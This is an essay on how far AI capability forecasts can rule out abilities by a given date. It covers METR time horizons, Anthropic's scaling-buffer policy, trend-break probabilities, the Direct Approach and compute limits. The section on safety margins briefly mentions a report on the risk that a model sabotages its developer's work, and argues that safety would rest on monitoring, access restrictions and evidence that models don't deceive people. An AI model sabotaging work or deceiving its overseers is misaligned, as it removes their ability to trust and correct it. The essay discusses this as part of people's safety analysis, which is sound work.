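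It also matters whose models the forecast covers. METR's worst case for OpenAI was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Two months before that date, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's forecast was only about OpenAI, so this estimate doesn't contradict it. But if the forecast had been used as a limit for the whole industry, it would have had almost no margin left.

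### Safety margins between tests

Developers don't test their models continuously, so a safety policy has to allow for a dangerous ability appearing between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, relied on a margin of compute. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The tests were supposed to include a "scaling buffer", so that a model that passed would still be safely below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in scale.

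How long such a margin lasts depends on whether the factor of six counts only compute or also better algorithms. If it counts only compute, which grows fourfold a year, the margin lasts about 15 months. If it also counts better algorithms and effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the margin lasts about nine months. Epoch AI's more recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year would raise that growth to fortyfold and shorten the margin to just under six months.

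Showing that the margin existed was harder. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Research at the time supports the admission, since the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues could predict only about a fourfold increase in compute ahead.

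A margin also depends on the test measuring everything the current model can do. In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Drawing more answers per problem raised Minerva's MATH score by half. Leaving out such techniques can use up much of a sixfold margin before training continues. Scores of zero don't help much, because the rule of three limits only the success rate of the model that was tested.

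In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its then-current model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it wanted. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, schedules risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed, or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks. The timing depends on the calendar and Anthropic's judgment instead of a multiple of compute.

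The policy also relies less on showing that an ability is absent. For sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic expects the early safety argument to rest heavily on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. These protections can still work if a capability forecast is wrong.

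### Claims with a date

Negative forecasts about AI in general are the hardest to support. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted something like this in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

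A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so it does not rule out 2026. But the survey shows how uncertain even experts are about when a capability will arrive. The respondents had to predict how much compute developers would buy, how developers would train their models, and which of the models' skills mathematics would require. They answered only three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

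Todd also gave a 7 percent probability that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. One surprise doesn't prove that this forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 7 percent probability should happen about one time in 14. But Todd calls the forecast "woefully off" and blames an assumption that producing new insights would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

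### How to allow for a break

A forecaster who extends a trend can allow for a break by asking how often similar trends have broken. Suppose breaks arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year. The probability of no break in the next h years is then e^(−λh). Since λ is unknown, the forecaster has to average this probability over all possible values of λ, giving more weight to those that better fit the record.

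The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with little other information, starts by giving each rate a weight proportional to λ^(−1/2). After k breaks in T years, the weight is proportional to λ^(k−1/2)·e^(−λT), and the average comes to

P(no break in the next h years) = (T / (T + h))^(k + 0.5)

With a record of four years, this gives:

| Breaks so far | No break in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
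|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 89% | 82% | 71% |
| 1 | 84% | 72% | 54% | 35% |
| 2 | 74% | 57% | 36% | 18% |

The ECI has about four years of useful data and one clear break. If a two-year forecast assumes no further break, that assumption therefore has only about a 54 percent chance of holding, much lower than the 90 percent that the earlier example gave each premise.

The forecast's chance of being wrong can be lower than 46 percent, because a break makes it wrong only if progress speeds up enough and soon enough. Suppose a capability needs a score of 200 on an index that stands at 155 and rises by 15 points a year. On trend, the score will be 185 in two years. If the rate doubles, the index will reach 200 by then only if the doubling comes within the first year. The chance of a break in that year is 28 percent. If half of all breaks are accelerations at least that large, the chance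 of reaching 200 in two years is about 14 percent, ignoring the possibility of several breaks. A forecaster who wants to keep the risk below 5 percent can't rule out the capability for two years, but can probably rule it out for one, because the index would reach only 185 in a year even if the rate doubled tomorrow.

Some breaks in the trend would not bring the capability any sooner. Progress could slow down, or speed up only on other tasks, as in 2024, when most indices accelerated but WeirdML did not. A higher index score also may not bring a capability that depends on something the benchmarks don't test.

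The number of past breaks is also uncertain. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index. Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals or made an unusually large, one-time increase in compute. Or the acceleration could have been real and lasting, because models were learning general skills for long tasks or making researchers much more productive. Todd thought the explanations without a lasting acceleration were more likely. Counting Mythos as a second break would lower the two-year figure from 54 to 36 percent.

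Tests may also miss a recent break. If they can detect breaks only in the first three years of the four-year record, then T is 3. The forecast has to cover the fourth year as well as the next two, so the chance of no break falls to (3/6)^1.5, or 35 percent.

The assumption of a constant rate could fail in either direction. If AI speeds up AI research, breaks may come more often. Because companies copy methods that work, breaks may also come in clusters and then stop for a while once everyone has adopted the latest method. People also tend to analyse records that seem to have bent, which makes breaks look more common than they are. The choice of prior matters most when the record has no breaks. A prior that gives every rate equal weight changes the exponent to k + 1, which lowers the two-year figure from 82 to 67 percent with no past breaks and from 54 to 44 percent with one.

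### Why the Direct Approach can't rule out early arrival

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to infer human-level ability from a loss curve without testing any particular skill. The method, called the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent. Otherwise the expert could use the model's mistakes to tell them apart.

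The method treats the floor E as the natural unpredictability of human text, so the loss above the floor, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time. The judge starts with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote it, and stops once the odds reach 9 to 1 either way. On average this takes 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, units of evidence, and each token of human text provides L − E units. Real people notice less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor s:

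tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E)

With Hoffmann's constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.23 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about 8 tokens to identify its writing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, which raises this to about 410 tokens. It uses 5,600 tokens as the length of a typical scientific paper. For a judge to need that many, the loss would have to be within about 0.017 of the floor. Reaching that loss would take roughly 10³¹ operations with Hoffmann's constants, or about 2 × 10²⁹ with Besiroglu's later refit. The required length affects the compute even more than the choice of constants does. With Hoffmann's constants, each tenfold increase in length multiplies the compute by about three million, and Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for the length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

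The result is an upper bound on the compute needed, because being indistinguishable from an expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go extremely well but not like a human. Developers may find a way to produce scientific reasoning with much less compute than it takes to copy scientists' writing almost perfectly. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimates, shrinking their distance from 10²⁵ operations by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 10³² became 10³⁰.

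Even the upper bound depends on several assumptions. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the result as a forecast conditional on scaling laws continuing as they have. Readers of Barnett's blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that important papers go beyond earlier ones, so a model could imitate typical papers without making discoveries, and that science requires experiments as well as text. Barnett accepted some of these points, and wrote in the post that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

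The lack of transformative AI so far provides some evidence about how much compute it needs. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this evidence by modeling transformative AI as arriving at random, at a rate that rises with the compute of the largest training run. In Epoch AI's version, ten times the compute roughly doubles the rate. The failure of a run with 10²⁵ operations to produce transformative AI therefore lowers the chance that slightly larger runs will, but is little evidence about much larger ones. This inference is much weaker than ruling out every run below the upper bound.

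### Limits on power, chips and data

Resource limits can support a different kind of negative forecast. A training run's compute is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run. A discovery about training can't increase the number of chips already made, and new chips and power stations take time to build, so a forecaster can often estimate how many will exist in a year or two.

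Developers can run the same chips for longer, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft limit on run length. A company whose runs now take 100 days could therefore increase its compute by at most a factor of 3.65 without more or better chips. Spending is also limited. In Epoch AI's interactive model, the 80 percent interval for maximum spending is 0.0137 to 1.46 percent of the world's yearly economic output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 would cost $61 million.

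With such figures, a forecaster can say with some confidence that nobody will carry out a training run of a certain size by a certain date. The forecaster can also use a loss curve to put a limit on how low the loss can go with a given recipe. But this doesn't rule out an ability unless the forecaster also knows the least compute the ability requires. Suppose developers can use at most 10²⁸ operations next year, and the Direct Approach gives 10³¹ as the upper limit on what an ability needs. The ability could still need only 10²⁷, so comparing the two upper limits can't show that developers have too little compute.

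Better algorithms weaken the forecast further, because they reduce the compute needed. If they cut it tenfold a year, a company whose compute stopped growing today could, a year from now, do what currently takes ten times as much compute. Limits on data are even weaker grounds for a negative forecast. A limit based on how one training recipe uses data can disappear when the recipe changes, as happened with the 2020 conjecture about maximum performance.

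### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd's examples include:

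| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

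Todd's own forecasts on both tests were well above the average. Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. A score that has doubled from 2 to 4 percent may later double from 10 to 20 percent, rather than rise by two points to 12.

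The same acceleration in reasoning and coding affected most of the measures, so these misses are not independent. They show that forecasters underestimated one large change, which is weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next one than several independent misses would be. Some negative forecasts also held up. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

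Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters predicted 60 percent for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best result was 72.6.

A negative forecast can become outdated within weeks when the trend is steepening. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the estimate because progress might have sped up. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

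Other forecasts have been too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. Measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. An older analysis from the forecasting site Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

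### Benchmarks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolating from benchmarks greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have released data on tasks their models complete inside the companies. Naam compared the time horizons in these data with those implied by the models' ECI scores, all at 80 percent success. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the ECI implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

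Benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so a large gap between benchmarks and real work is plausible. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, and the doubling time is five months, real work would follow the benchmarks about two years later. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

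Four months is a short record, and the ECI is an indirect way to estimate a time horizon. Some tasks employees give to models may be impossible, which would make the internal horizon look too short. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, because of the gap, a forecaster can be more confident that AI won't reliably do a week of ordinary research work by a certain date than that it won't reach a week on a benchmark.

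The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved the other way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel describes having argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

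Mathematics was a major reason for the reversal. Ord had pointed out that there is little evidence that current models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel also thinks they matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method works, and a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could make rapid progress. If Patel is right, a model's clear weaknesses are a poor basis for ruling out an achievement, because the model may succeed without overcoming them. But the reversal is only a change of opinion, and the new forecast could also be wrong.

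### The disagreement about what comes next

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

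Their main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. They estimate that AI's own contribution has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their simplest method extends the recent rate of improvement in research taste, which is the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It gives a date in July or September 2027. Their other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

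Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 below 4 percent. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, which is reasonable, although METR's estimate of AI's share was very uncertain. If the speed-up is real, anyone who had used the model to rule it out at the 95 percent level would have been wrong almost immediately.

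Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. Patel (2026) hosted a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent.

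Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably accelerate a great deal, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would soon disappear. For progress to accelerate that much, AI systems doing research would have to keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement would have to help produce the next. Erdil thinks the evidence that this could continue over many orders of magnitude is too weak to make it likely. Smooth scaling curves can't settle the question, because they describe what happens as developers add compute, and the disagreement is about what AI systems could discover without more of it.

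Erdil's later date rules out little in the near term. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
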